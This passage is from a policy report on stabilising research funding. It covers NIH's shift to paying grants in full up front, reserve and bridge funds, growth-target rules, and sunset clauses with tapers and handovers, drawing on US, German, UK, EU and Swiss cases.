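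Up-front payment also smooths a surge. If an agency already pays this way, doubling its budget in one year raises new grants from 200 to 400 a year, and they stay there. An agency that switches in the same year as the doubling makes 240, 280, 320, 360 and 400 new grants in successive years, with no trough. The best time to switch is therefore during a surge, when the new money can cover the cost. A new program has no old grants to pay off, so it can pay up front from the start without a transition loss.

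A short grant costs less to pay up front than a long one. Berg points out that paying a four-year grant in full uses money that could have started three others of the same size that year, while paying a two-year grant in full displaces only one.

Up-front payment weakens the funder's control, since it no longer decides each year whether to continue a grant. NIH loses little control this way because it renewed nearly every grant anyway, and AAMC's *NIH Forward Funding* notes that grantees still have to submit yearly progress reports. Grantees are not fully protected, however. Berg explains that the money stays in the US Treasury until they spend it, so a government that cancels a grant can keep the rest. NIH rarely did this before 2025. According to a Supreme Court dissent cited by the Congressional Research Service, fewer than six grants were terminated midstream between 2012 and January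 2025. By April 2026 the health department had terminated 1,392 NIH awards with $539 million unspent. A foundation that transfers the whole sum to a university protects its grantees better but gives up more control.

### NIH's switch and the response from Congress

Between 2021 and 2024, NIH paid the full cost of about 11% of its new and renewed research project grants up front, but only 1% of R01s, according to AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026). Starting in 2025, its policy was to set aside half of its funding for new and renewed research project grants to pay awards in full up front. NIH said this would free later budgets from the cost of old projects.

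Berg finds some truth in that argument but doubts that it was the real reason. The administration made the proposal together with a 40% cut in NIH's appropriation, and he suspects that it wanted a budget with few commitments so that it could hand NIH's money to the states as block grants. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. He also objects, more practically, that the administration could have asked for extra money during the transition to replace the lost projects, but did not.

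NIH also made the 2025 switch in a hurry. Delays and terminations had left its grant spending about 20% behind the previous year's from May to July, and it had to commit the rest by the end of September. Paying grants in full up front let it commit several years of money with one award. Most of the up-front awards came in the last three months of the fiscal year, and their value rose from $960 million in 2024 to $2.2 billion. AAMC finds 367 R01s among them in 2025, counting only new and renewed grants whose funding covers exactly the whole project, while Berg finds 743 using a looser definition. Both find very few in 2024.

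If applications had not risen in 2025, NIH's success rate for research project grants would have fallen from 18.5% to about 14.7%, instead of 13.0%. The drop in awards therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the decline. Up-front payment cannot explain all of that drop, because other disruptions also affected awards. The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025* (2025) describes well-scoring grants that NIH put off until the following year, presumably because of the new policy. But it also reports that NIH's two neuroscience-focused institutes made 77% fewer new grants than usual between late January and late March, months before the rush to pay up front.

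The number of researchers who won R01s fell from 7,720 to 5,885, according to NIH figures in AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. NIH leaders acknowledged that up-front payment had probably contributed to the drop in awards to early-career researchers. In July 2025, the National Cancer Institute had estimated that it would fund 4% of applications for R01s and R21s (two-year exploratory grants) in the next fiscal year, down from 9%. A fall on that scale is plausible for a funder that starts paying half its new money up front. In the example agency, $100 million would pay for 100 grants by installments and another $100 million would pay for 20 in full, for a total of 120 grants instead of 200.

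Congress responded in its February 2026 appropriations act. Section 240 bars NIH from committing more money to the later years of multi-year awards in fiscal year 2026 than it did in 2025. The accompanying statement expressed "strong concern" about success rates. Senators Capito and Baldwin had proposed a tighter limit, at the 2024 level, but negotiators loosened it, apparently at the insistence of the White House budget office, according to Berg. He estimated that staying at the 2025 level instead of returning to the 2024 level would reduce the number of new and renewed grants in 2026 by about 970, or roughly a tenth. Congress could have prevented this reduction with a 4% larger appropriation, or 6.7% including inflation.

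NIH stayed close to the limit. AAMC estimates that in 2026 NIH paid $1.9 billion up front to 22% of new and renewed research project grants, compared with 25% in 2025 and 10% in 2024. New and renewed awards of all kinds fell by 19% in 2025 but ended 2026 only 2% below their 2024 level.

The worked example predicts this recovery once the share of up-front grants stops rising, because awards paid in full in 2025 required no payments in 2026. In Berg's model, that saving would have funded about 600 more grants if NIH had returned to its old practice. A larger share of up-front awards also went to small two-year R21s (56% in 2026), and the terminated grants left fewer installments to pay. These figures cannot separate the three effects.

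The number of grants NIH awarded, including yearly continuations, kept falling, from about 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600 in 2026. This drop overstates the decline in research, because a grant that NIH pays in full upfront counts only in its first year, even though the project continues.

The limit applies only to 2026. For fiscal year 2027, the administration has proposed paying every new and renewed research project grant in full. If NIH made this change in a single year with four-year grants, as in Berg's model, the number of new awards would fall by about 75%. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports that a stopgap law holds spending at the previous year's levels until December 11. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the funding and the protective language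 as unsettled.

### Saving during the boom

A reserve holds money for whoever turns out to need it, whereas up-front payment sets it aside for projects the funder has already chosen. Freeman and Van Reenen propose that research grants include an extra "stabilization" overhead, which universities would have to put into a fund. When research spending leveled off, the fund would pay for bridge support, short-term money that keeps a research group going between grants.

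They do not say how large the payment should be. Suppose the example agency adds 3% to its grant spending while it grows from $1,000 million to $2,000 million in five equal steps. It spends $8,000 million over those years, so the universities save $240 million, which could have funded 48 more five-year grants. If the real budget then falls by 10.9% over three years, the agency makes 73 fewer new grants a year, or 218 in total. Covering half the usual costs of 218 laboratories would take $109 million a year, so the fund could support all of them at that level for about two years.

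An advantage of this design is that universities pay in according to how much grant money they win, so those that expand most in the boom, and have the most to lose, save the most. But the fund may also encourage them to expand further, since they know it will cover part of their losses.

The harder problem is deciding who should control the money. A university that holds its own fund has a strong incentive to spend it during the boom, on the hiring and building that bring in more grants. It could also obey the rule without saving anything extra, by using the fund for bridge support it would have paid for anyway. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the university's bridge spending with earlier years as well as check the account balance.

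An agency would have trouble holding the reserve itself. Agencies are under strong pressure to commit a year's money before the year ends, as NIH's rush in 2025 showed, and a legislature looking for savings might take whatever an agency had put aside. An independent trustee could hold the money more safely and release it under a rule written in advance. A rule that released money when the agency's budget stopped keeping up with research costs would have worked after 2003. But in 2025 NIH's total spending on outside grants barely changed while new awards fell by a fifth, so a trigger based on the number of new awards would work better.

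Freeman and Van Reenen also suggest moving part of companies' research tax credits into a fund for basic research. That would give the reserve a source of income outside the yearly budget, but companies would lose some of the subsidy for their own research. They concede that the outcome of either proposal is hard to assess on current evidence. The overhead proposal would also be hard to sell to an administration that has tried to cap overhead at 15%.

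### When a bridge is worth paying for

Bridge money works best when the gap is short and the next grant is likely. In the fiscal year that began in October 2025, for example, the federal government was shut down until mid-November, and by the end of that month NIH had awarded only about 5% of the usual amount. By the end of March it had made 54% fewer new and renewed awards than two years earlier, but by September the shortfall had shrunk to 2%.

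A university could have covered much of such a delay cheaply. If it has 40 laboratories, each with a $1 million annual grant, and eight of those grants end each year, covering half the expenses of those eight laboratories for six months would cost $2 million, or 5% of its yearly grant income. But universities plan such support from past patterns of awards, so the right size for the reserve is hardest to judge in the years when it matters.

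Bridge funding also suited the terminated grants, because NIH later reinstated many of them, but the amounts were larger. The 1,392 awards still terminated in April 2026 had $539 million unspent, or about $387,000 each. A foundation that gave each grantee $50,000 in emergency money would spend about $70 million and replace about an eighth of the loss. That might keep one or two people per grantee employed until an appeal succeeded.

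NIH institutes use a bridge award, the R56, to give a year or two of support to some applicants whose R01 proposals just missed the cutoff, so that they can gather more data and reapply. The R56 comes out of the same budget as ordinary grants, so in a slump each award leaves less money for the R01s that its holders are seeking.

The case for a bridge also weakens as a slump continues. Suppose it costs $200,000 to keep a laboratory's team together for a year, and $500,000 to rebuild the team if the laboratory breaks up and then wins a grant. The bridge saves money only if the chance of winning is above 40%. In 2003, NIH funded 49.4% of applications to continue an existing R01, so an average laboratory would have passed the test. By 2006 the figure was 35.0%, and it would have failed. (Resubmitted applications do better than first attempts, so a laboratory that had missed once would have had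 somewhat better odds than these.)

Laboratories needed bridge funding for longer by 2006. Only 42% of successful continuation applications that year were funded on the first submission, down from 62% in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen estimate that resubmitting delays a project by perhaps a year.

After the NIH budget doubled, grant success rates stayed low for two decades. No reserve of a plausible size could have supported laboratories for that long, and trying would have kept postdocs waiting even longer for jobs that did not exist. In a slump like that, bridge money does more good if it pays for people to leave in an orderly way, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's two-year phase-out does for investigators it stops supporting. A fund could pay a postdoc's salary for a final year, whether or not the laboratory survives, so she can finish a paper or look for work in industry.

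## Steady real-growth targets and multi-year budgets

A reserve runs out if a slump lasts long enough. Many scientists and universities would therefore prefer to prevent the stall, with a promise that the research budget will grow slightly faster than costs every year. The promise can take the form of a rule:

next year's budget = this year's budget × (1 + inflation) × (1 + real growth)

A program with a $1,000 million budget, 2.7% inflation and a target of 3% real growth would get $1,058 million next year. Of the $58 million increase, $27 million would cover higher costs and $31 million would pay for more research.

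| Real growth a year | Years to double in real terms | Years to double in cash, at 2.7% inflation | Drop in openings if growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 12 | 36% |
| 4% | 18 | 11 | 42% |
| 5% | 14 | 9 | 48% |
| 6% | 12 | 8 | 52% |

The last column assumes, as before, that the number of researchers grows with the real budget and that 5% of them leave each year. Even a field that has grown by 3% a year for decades loses more than a third of its openings when the growth stops, so a steady target helps only as long as the funder keeps to it.

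A goal of doubling a budget is vague unless it specifies whether to adjust for inflation. At 2.7% inflation, a government can double a budget in cash over twelve years while providing only 3% real growth a year. A doubling goal also sets no funding level for the year after the doubling ends, whereas a growth rule sets one for every year. Campaigners may still prefer a doubling goal because it is easier to win votes for a single number with a date.

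### Which prices the rule should follow

If a funder uses the wrong price index, research can grow more slowly than intended even when the funder keeps its promise. Suppose a government promises annual budget growth of 3% above consumer-price inflation, but consumer prices rise by 2% a year and research costs rise by 3%. The budget grows by 5.1% a year, but the amount of research it can fund grows by only 2% and takes 35 years to double instead of 23.

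NIH's supporters use the BRDPI for this reason. In his 1995 lecture *Biomedical Research Enters the Steady State*, NIH director Harold Varmus applied it to a congressional plan that would have held the agency's budget about 3% below its 1995 level until 2002. With research costs rising 4.3% a year, NIH would have lost nearly a third of its purchasing power.

A big funder's spending can also push up salaries, which are a large part of research costs. If higher pay raises the research cost index used to adjust the budget, the rule releases more money, some of which goes into higher pay again. Consumer prices track research costs less well, but no single program can move them.

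The funder also has to set the budget before it knows what inflation will be. If the example program plans for 2.7% and costs rise by 5%, its $1,058 million buys only 0.7% more research. Returning to the promised growth path then takes a budget increase of about 8% the next year, when other programs will probably be asking for catch-up money too. Without a catch-up clause, the program's budget stays below that path permanently.

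### Tying research to the size of the economy

A government can instead aim to spend a fixed share of GDP on research. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Perils of Complacency* reprints recommendations that combine the two approaches. Under them, federal spending on basic research would grow by at least 4% a year in real terms, close to the average rate between 1975 and 1992, and reach at least 0.3% of GDP by 2032.

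The two targets are compatible only for a time. If the economy grows by 2.2% a year, about what the academy assumed, a budget growing by 4% doubles its share of GDP in about 40 years. Once that share reaches the target ratio, the budget can grow only as fast as GDP.

Tying the research budget to GDP also exposes laboratories to recessions. If GDP fell by 4% and the budget fell with it, an agency that had already promised 80% of its money to existing grants would have to cut new awards by 20%. Basing the budget on average GDP over several years would spread out the cut. If the government instead keeps the budget unchanged, research spending rises as a share of GDP, and the country appears to make progress toward its target only because GDP fell.

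National ratios are even harder to use as budget rules, because they include research that companies pay for. The academy also recommends a goal of at least 3.3% of GDP for all US research and development, which no legislature can meet by itself. The United Kingdom had a similar goal of 2.4% by 2027. In 2022 its statistics office found that it had been undercounting research by small companies, and the country appeared to have already reached the goal under the corrected figures.

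### Who has asked for what

Varmus and the Harvard biologist Marc Kirschner initially supported rapid growth in NIH's budget. In the early 1990s, they and Michael Bishop advised the new president to raise it by 15% a year, doubling it in five years. A year later, as NIH's new director, Varmus called this unrealistic and said he hoped only to stay ahead of inflation.

Twenty years later, after a budget doubling and its aftermath, both men argued for predictable funding. Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014), in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, proposed that Congress and the White House add a five-year projected fiscal plan to the budget process and update it with each year's spending bills. The figures would not be binding, and the plan's value would depend on their accuracy, since universities would soon learn to ignore projections that Congress regularly missed.

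The American Academy of Arts and Sciences asks for multi-year appropriations for research agencies, along with a rolling plan covering five to ten years. With funding committed in advance, an agency could adjust its grants and buildings before its budget changed.

A multi-year budget differs from giving an agency several years to spend one year's money, which Congress already does. The White House's *National Science Foundation* (2026), the text of its budget request for fiscal year 2027, asks for $3.41 billion for the foundation's research account, available until September 30, 2028. NSF would have two years to commit the money but no assurance about the next year's amount.

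The highest growth target comes from people who would receive the money. The Ad Hoc Group for Medical Research's *The Ad Hoc Group Fiscal Year 2027 Recommendation* supports NIH budget growth of inflation plus 4–6%. For 2027 the coalition adds 6% to a projected 2.7% rise in the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index (BRDPI) and asks for at least $51.303 billion. An increase of 8.7% every year would be closer to a surge than to the sustained and predictable growth the group describes, because it would double NIH's cash budget in a little over eight years, faster than the ten-year doubling that President Bush proposed for the physical sciences.

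The coalition had also asked for $51.3 billion the year before, but Congress increased NIH's funding by only 0.9%. If the coalition had carried the missed growth forward, it would have asked for about $55.8 billion in 2027. Instead, it bases each year's target on whatever Congress last provided, so the target works as an opening position in that year's negotiations.

### The case against a guaranteed rise

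Alberts and colleagues want predictable growth, but they warn that the present system has "no built-in regulator." Universities and laboratories quickly absorb each increase and then need a larger one. Laboratory heads also train many more scientists than are needed to replace them.

A growth target does not stop laboratories from training more researchers than their field has room for. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers grows by 3% a year while 5% leave, so it has room for 80 newcomers in the first year. If laboratories train 100, 20 will not find a place. If training grows in step with the field, about 230 people will have failed to find a place after ten years. Alberts and colleagues therefore pair their fiscal plan with limits on entry. They would gradually move graduate students from research grants to fellowships and training grants, cap the years a postdoc can spend on federal grants,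 and employ more permanent staff scientists.

Another objection is that a guaranteed rise removes the pressure to choose. In the steady state that Varmus described in 1995, a new program can begin only when an old one ends. With 3% real growth, a funder can start something new every year without closing anything. After 23 years, half of its budget could be new, and it would never have had to decide whether the older half was still worth paying for. Physics Today's *Nature examines instability in US federal science budgeting* (2012) summarizes an editorial that favors predictability but concedes that US agencies can take up a new idea and fund it within a year. This rarely happens in Europe, where some programs keep their support long after their best years.

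The case for a guaranteed budget depends largely on which projects scarcity eliminates. If it eliminates the weakest, a guarantee keeps wasteful work funded. Alberts and colleagues think that very low success rates instead make applicants and reviewers cautious, so unusual projects disappear first. They base this on observation and experience, not a measured comparison. Either way, a funder can guarantee the total budget without guaranteeing any grant, by making every project compete for renewal.

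Falling research productivity complicates the choice of a growth rate. *The US Science System Needs Reform, Not Arbitrary Funding Cuts*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites a 2020 estimate that research effort must double every 13 years to keep economic growth constant. Funding would have to grow about 5.5% a year in real terms, so a 3% target would fall short. ITIF concludes that agencies should change how they fund research, for example by supporting exceptional scientists for longer and offering prizes. The estimate covers research across the economy, and a young field may still have easier discoveries left to make.

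### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany has kept a promise to increase research funding for longer than any other country discussed here. Under the Pact for Research and Innovation, the federal government and the 16 states agree on a yearly increase for the German Research Foundation, which funds university research, and for four networks of research institutes, including the Max Planck Society.

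| Years | Promised increase a year, in cash |
|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 3% |
| 2011–2015 | 5% |
| 2016–2020 | 3% |
| 2021–2030 | 3% |

These increases double a budget between 2005 and 2025. Consumer prices rose by about half over that period, so real growth was roughly 1.5% a year. The governments agreed to the 5% rate in 2009, during a deep recession, which is good evidence that the commitment could survive pressure on public budgets.

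Inflation did more damage than the recession. Under the Pact, governments promise a percentage increase in cash, with no adjustment for prices. German consumer prices rose by about 19% over the four years from 2021 to 2024, while four increases of 3% compound to 12.6%, so the funding lost nearly 6% of its value even though the governments kept their promise. An inflation-plus rule would have prevented the loss, but it would have required increases of nearly 10% in 2022 and 9% in 2023.

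The United Kingdom has twice tried to plan research funding a decade ahead. In 2004 the government published a ten-year framework that aimed to raise national research spending from 1.9% of GDP to 2.5% by 2014. A new government took office in 2010 and ended the growth by freezing the science budget at £4.6 billion a year in cash. Ministers still protected the budget from the deeper cuts made elsewhere, and the framework may have contributed to that decision.

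The Labour Party promised ten-year budgets for key research institutions before it won the 2024 election, and the 2025 Industrial Strategy included a ten-year settlement for the National Quantum Computing Centre. But the Treasury's plans for research run only to 2029–30. Total government spending on research is due to rise from £20.4 billion in 2025–26 to £22.6 billion in 2029–30, or about 2.6% a year before inflation. The later years of a ten-year budget therefore depend on money that a future government has yet to allocate, and no such budget has been through a change of government.

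### Promises written into US law

The United States often puts growth targets into authorizations, which permit spending without providing the money. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, counts four laws in twenty years that authorized doubling NSF's budget, none of which led to a doubling. The 2002 law authorized $9.8 billion for its final year, but Congress appropriated $5.89 billion. The America COMPETES Act of 2007 authorized growth of 12.7% a year for NSF and two other research accounts, which actually grew by 6.6%.

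The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF | Appropriated | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion | 54% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |
| 2027 | $18.9 billion | undecided | |

Congress authorized about $62 billion for the law's first four years and provided about $37 billion. In the first year, the law's three main research agencies together received 12% less than authorized, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. Semiconductor companies fared better because, as Widder points out, Congress provided their money in the law itself.

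He also calculates that NSF's 2026 appropriation buys almost exactly what its 2006 appropriation did. If the agency's budget had grown by 3% a year in real terms since 2006, it would have reached about $15.8 billion in 2026. Growth of 3.6% a year would have brought it to the $17.8 billion that Congress authorized, which four doubling plans did not deliver.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 went further than an authorization by setting yearly amounts for a few NIH programs and letting Congress provide them outside the usual spending caps. One was the BRAIN Initiative, which develops tools for studying the brain and was due to receive $1,511 million over ten years. Congress provided the scheduled amounts in the years below, but BRAIN's budget still fell sharply.

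| Fiscal year | Scheduled under the Cures Act | Regular appropriation | Total for BRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $100 million | $460 million | $560 million |
| 2022 | $152 million | $468 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $450 million | $230 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $172 million | $230 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $91 million | $230 million | $321 million |

When the scheduled amount jumped in 2023, Congress halved the regular appropriation, so the total kept rising gently. In 2024 the scheduled amount fell by $278 million. Congress would have had to more than double the regular appropriation to make up for the drop, but left it unchanged. The total fell by 41% that year and by another 20% in 2025.

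The schedule was public in 2016, so predictability alone did not protect the program. A smoother schedule would have helped, with the same $1,511 million paid out in amounts that grew by 5% a year, from $120 million to $186 million. Congress could still have cut the regular appropriation, so a program with two funding sources needs a commitment on their combined amount.

### When a target binds

| Promise | Legal form | Who pays | What happened |
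|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Pact | Agreement between governments, subject to yearly budgets | Federal government and 16 states | Cash increases survived a recession but fell behind inflation |
| UK framework of 2004 | Government plan | Central government | A new government froze the budget after six years |
| CHIPS and Science Act | Permission to spend | US Congress | NSF received about half the authorized amount by the fourth year |
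| Cures Act, for BRAIN | Yearly amounts outside the spending caps | US Congress | Congress paid the amounts but halved the regular budget |

The legal strength of a funding commitment explains less of its success than one might expect. Germany's Pact has worked better than the Cures Act's schedule, although it is weaker in law because parliaments must still vote the money each year.

The number of funders probably explains more. The federal government and the states split the cost of the Max Planck Society about equally, so a state that withholds a euro puts at risk the matching federal euro and its standing with 16 other governments. The arrangement still came under strain at times, and the federal government paid for the whole increase from 2016 to 2020. Having many funders also makes a commitment hard to raise. The 17 governments kept the annual increase at 3% when inflation was close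 to 7%.

Large physics projects show a similar contrast. Physics Today describes how CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider with a fixed five-year budget from 20 member states. The United States canceled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993 after spending nearly $2 billion. Two projects and one national pact cannot separate the effect of shared payment from other differences between Europe and the United States, but they are consistent with shared payment making funding steadier.

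### The US budgets for 2026 and 2027

The 2026 US budgets tested how well yearly appropriations hold up without a multi-year commitment. The White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 57% and NIH's by 41%. Congress cut NSF's by about 3% and raised NIH's slightly, though this was NIH's third consecutive increase below inflation. The need for a second party's agreement protected these budgets, much as the need for the states' agreement protects research budgets in Germany.

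The White House and congressional committees again disagree over funding for 2027. The White House has requested $3.96 billion for NSF, while the House committee has proposed $7 billion and the Senate committee $8.83 billion, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. Widder reports that the request would lower the share of proposals NSF funds from 19% to 7%. The Senate bill would give NIH $49 billion, according to WWNR Radio's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects*.

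Congress was less successful at controlling the money afterward. NSF withheld $1.4 billion of its 2026 research money, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). An NSF spokesman said the agency had moved the money to priorities in line with the administration's. The newspaper's sources said these included AI and quantum computing, according to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*. NSF normally has two years to commit its research money, so it did not expire when the fiscal year ended, which probably made it easier to hold some back.

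A stable total can also hide large cuts. Widder's *IMHO* (2026) compares 2024 and 2026, two years in which NSF's research account received the same $7,176.5 million. Funding for the agency's newest directorate, for technology and partnerships, grew by 46%, while the combined funding of the six older research directorates fell by 16%. All six fell more than 5% below their 2024 levels, although Congress had said that no directorate should. A growth target for a whole agency therefore gives little security to any one field, and a target for one field may be met by cutting neighboring fields.

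In *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), Akin, a law firm that follows the budget, expects the Democrats who will lead the appropriations committees from January to seek limits on "pocket rescissions." In these, the president asks to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress has to act. Such limits would do more for a growth target than raising it would, because the administration can defeat any target by not spending the money.

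By late November 2026 the Senate had passed none of its 2027 spending bills, and Akin thought another stopgap law was the easiest way out. If that law kept funding flat in cash terms, as the current one largely does, a 2.7% rise in costs would cut research funding by about 2.6% in real terms. Congress could write an inflation adjustment for research into its stopgap laws, so that research budgets kept pace with costs when it failed to agree on new ones, and shrank only if it voted to cut them.

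## Sunset clauses and transition plans

A sunset clause ends a program on a date fixed at the start, and a transition plan sets out who will pay for what afterward. A funder can set an end date even if it cannot promise that the budget will keep growing. Knowing the date lets universities, laboratory heads and students make smaller multi-year commitments, although it doesn't reduce the loss of money.

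Suppose a program admits 20 doctoral students a year and supports each for five years, so that it supports 100 at a time. The funder stops paying at the end of year 10.

| Notice before the end | Students the program decides not to admit | Students left with unfinished doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 |
| One year | 20 | 60 |
| Two years | 40 | 40 |
| Four years | 80 | 0 |

If the program stops admitting students when it gets four years' notice, it shrinks from 100 students to 80, 60, 40 and 20 without anyone having to leave. The 80 people it would have admitted can enter another field before spending years on this one. The funder also pays for 200 fewer student-years and can spend the savings on whatever should outlast the program.

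### End date, taper and handover

Besides setting an end date, the funder has to choose a taper, which is the schedule for reducing payments, and a handover, which is the arrangement for someone else to start paying.

If grantees have no end date, or don't believe the one they have, they keep hiring as though the money will continue. Without a taper, the budget can collapse on a date everyone knew about, as the BRAIN Initiative's did in 2024. Without a handover, useful work stops because nobody else has set money aside for it. The 2009 stimulus gave NIH a firm two-year limit but no taper or handover.

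### Getting people to believe the date

NSF's Engineering Research Centers are university groups that work with companies on large engineering problems. The first centers opened in 1985 with five-year awards and no fixed limit on how long they could be funded. The White House budget office then asked for an end point, and in 1987 NSF's governing board approved a term of 11 years, later cut to ten. After that, a center had to compete for a new award or "graduate", meaning continue without the program's money.

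According to the ERC Association's *NSF Program Management*, a history of how NSF ran the centers, most directors expected to win the new award because they thought a decade of results would beat any newcomer's proposal. Very few therefore planned for the end of NSF funding. In the first competition, in 1993, three of the four centers that had reached the end of their term won again, but none of the next six did. Of the 13 centers eligible from the first four groups, 10 applied and three won. Only one of those three, at MIT, lasted a second full term.

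Later centers planned for self-sufficiency earlier, partly because they had watched these failures and partly because NSF began to require a plan for it at the sixth-year review. When Williams and Lewis (2010) surveyed center directors for *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, about half of those whose bids had failed said that rejection had hurt their center's support from industry, and more than a third thought it had hurt their center's reputation.

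The National Science Foundation (NSF)'s current call for proposals, *Gen-4 Engineering Research Centers* (2024), rules out no-cost extensions, which let grantees spend leftover money after a grant's end date. This makes the end date firmer, but a center cannot save NSF money to spend on its transition after the grant ends. Some earlier centers avoided this problem by saving companies' membership fees instead.

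### How fast the payments fall

In 1994, NSF began tapering the last two years of center funding. At first, each of those years provided about 80% of the previous year's funding, and NSF then changed the rate to 67%. NSF wanted to put some pressure on centers to find other money while leaving them enough to survive as smaller groups, and it gave priority to students who needed to finish their dissertations. The 2024 terms follow the same pattern.

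| Year | Maximum NSF budget | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.5 million | |
| 2 | $4.5 million | +$1.0 million |
| 3 | $6.0 million | +$1.5 million |
| 4–8 | $6.0 million a year | none |
| 9 | $4.0 million | −$2.0 million |
| 10 | $2.6 million | −$1.4 million |
| 11 | 0 | −$2.6 million |

The largest drop still comes at the end. NSF could pay the same $6.6 million as $4.4 million one year and $2.2 million the next, so that no yearly drop exceeds $2.2 million.

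A two-year taper is also short compared with a doctorate. If the director of the example program kept admitting students until the taper began in year 9, the program would have 80 students that year and 60 the next. An NSF-style taper would fund 67 students and then 43, and 40 would still not have finished when it ended. The taper works for centers that start shrinking two years before it begins.

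NSF similarly phases out funding for centers that fail a renewal review. It reviews each center two years before the current award ends, so a failing center gets two more years of funding, with a cut of about a third in each. When the first two centers failed in 1987, NSF reduced their funding on this schedule to protect students.

Switzerland may taper funding less. Its National Centres of Competence in Research, university networks on topics of national importance, can each run for up to 12 years, according to *National Centres of Competence in Research*, a page from SERI, the government's research office. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) put CHF 345.1 million into the eight centers that began in 2010, SNSF's *Conclusion, but not the end* reports, an average of CHF 3.6 million a year each over a full term. For the eight that began in 2014, Research Professional News gives CHF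 85.9 million for the last four years, or CHF 2.7 million a year each. The lower figure suggests that funding falls late in the term, but it can't show how steeply because the two groups are different centers.

European Union (EU) funding for the Human Brain Project did not taper before the program ended. The project began in October 2013 with the aim of simulating the human brain on computers, and later concentrated on shared data and software for neuroscientists. It cost about €607 million over ten years, of which the EU paid about €406 million. The EU's last grant, €150 million for the three and a half years to September 2023, came to about €43 million a year, almost the same rate as the two grants before it. The project's successor, EBRAINS, then received €38 million for 2024–2026, or about €13 million a year. Yearly EU funding therefore fell by 70% in one step, even though the program's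 approximate end date had been known from the start.

### Finding the next payer

EBRAINS is an example of a funder handing over an organization without ensuring that others will cover its costs. The Human Brain Project's partners had set it up as a legal body by 2019, four years before the project ended, and European governments added it to their joint roadmap of research facilities in 2021. The roadmap identifies facilities as priorities, but each country still decides whether to fund them. When the project closed, its data and software therefore had a home, while most of the research groups had to find other grants. That may have been the right choice, since shared tools are harder to fund through ordinary grants than individual neuroscience projects are.

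The NIH Common Fund supports research that doesn't fit any single NIH institute, but it depends on the institutes to carry work forward after its own funding ends. Under its rules, a program must reach its goals within ten years and then leave the fund, and many programs get only five, according to the chemistry magazine C&EN (2014). Francis Collins, then NIH's director, called the fund "our venture capital space" and said that the institutes should adopt whatever worked. Under NIH's *Common Fund Program Lifecycle*, either a program's results prompt research that the institutes pay for, or the institutes or other bodies take over its products.

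The cost of adopting these programs looks manageable. The fund had $533 million in 2014. If each program lasted ten years and the endings were evenly spread, about $53 million of work would come up for adoption each year, less than 0.2% of what the institutes had to spend. Most of the institutes' money was already committed to existing grants, so the $53 million would have been nearer 1% of what was left. If the institutes adopted every program permanently, the cost would grow each year and reach 1.8% of NIH's whole budget after ten years.

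Some handovers worked. The Human Microbiome Project, which catalogued the microbes that live on and in people, led to many projects on particular diseases, funded by the institutes responsible for those diseases. The Interdisciplinary Research program, which expired in 2012, had less success. Its centers deliberately spanned the institutes, and Berg told C&EN that "it was a problem trying to find homes for them". Some of the centers closed. The Molecular Libraries program, which gave academic laboratories access to chemical screening previously available mostly to drug companies, also failed to find enough support, which Berg blamed on tight budgets.

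These failures have two causes that a funder could foresee. NIH describes Common Fund programs as work that no other funding body is likely to do, which justifies starting them but also suggests that a successor will be hard to find. The institutes also draw on the same congressional appropriation as the fund, and that appropriation was losing value to inflation when the first programs expired. A handover is safer if the next funder's income doesn't fall at the same time as the first funder's.

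The limit still applies. In its fiscal year 2027 budget request, NIH lists grants in a Common Fund nutrition program as receiving their final payment and plans 23 research-center awards, seven fewer than the year before.

Switzerland asks for handover plans at the start. Each center has at least one host university, and Swiss rules require "structural measures", which are lasting changes such as new professorships, research institutes or shared laboratories. The host universities often pay for these themselves. When it launched its newest group of centers, SNSF said in *Launch of the six new National Centres of Competence in Research* that the universities would continue to develop the fields, for example by financing professorships.

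Schaller, Mariotti and colleagues (2022), in *Structural measures of the National Centres of Competence in Research (NCCRs)*, count more than 150 new full professorships and more than 160 assistant professorships across 42 centers since 2001, or seven to eight per center. Universities also considered a center's topic when filling more than 75 existing chairs. Several successor institutes opened long before the funding ended. Geneva's center for research on emotions opened in 2005, the year its national program began, and still employed 60 people in 2022, five years after the program closed.

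The count comes from the funder, which chose the examples and says that its list is incomplete. The funder doesn't report how many posts or institutes disappeared, or how many of the professorships universities would have created anyway. Whatever the count, the design has the advantage of getting universities to commit early. A university that appoints a professor in year 3 does so while the program is still attractive, whereas one that receives a request in year 11 can simply refuse. The drawback is that the university is tied to the topic for the rest of that professor's career, even if the topic goes stale. A Swiss-style handover therefore suits a field that the funder expects to need for decades.

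### What the American centers kept

The best evidence on what happens after a planned ending is Williams and Lewis's survey of the directors of the 33 Engineering Research Centers that had graduated by January 2010. Twenty-seven still operated as university centers, and one of the other six had merged into its successor at MIT. Twenty-three of the surviving centers had kept the features that NSF cared about most, including interdisciplinary research, industry involvement and a role for undergraduates.

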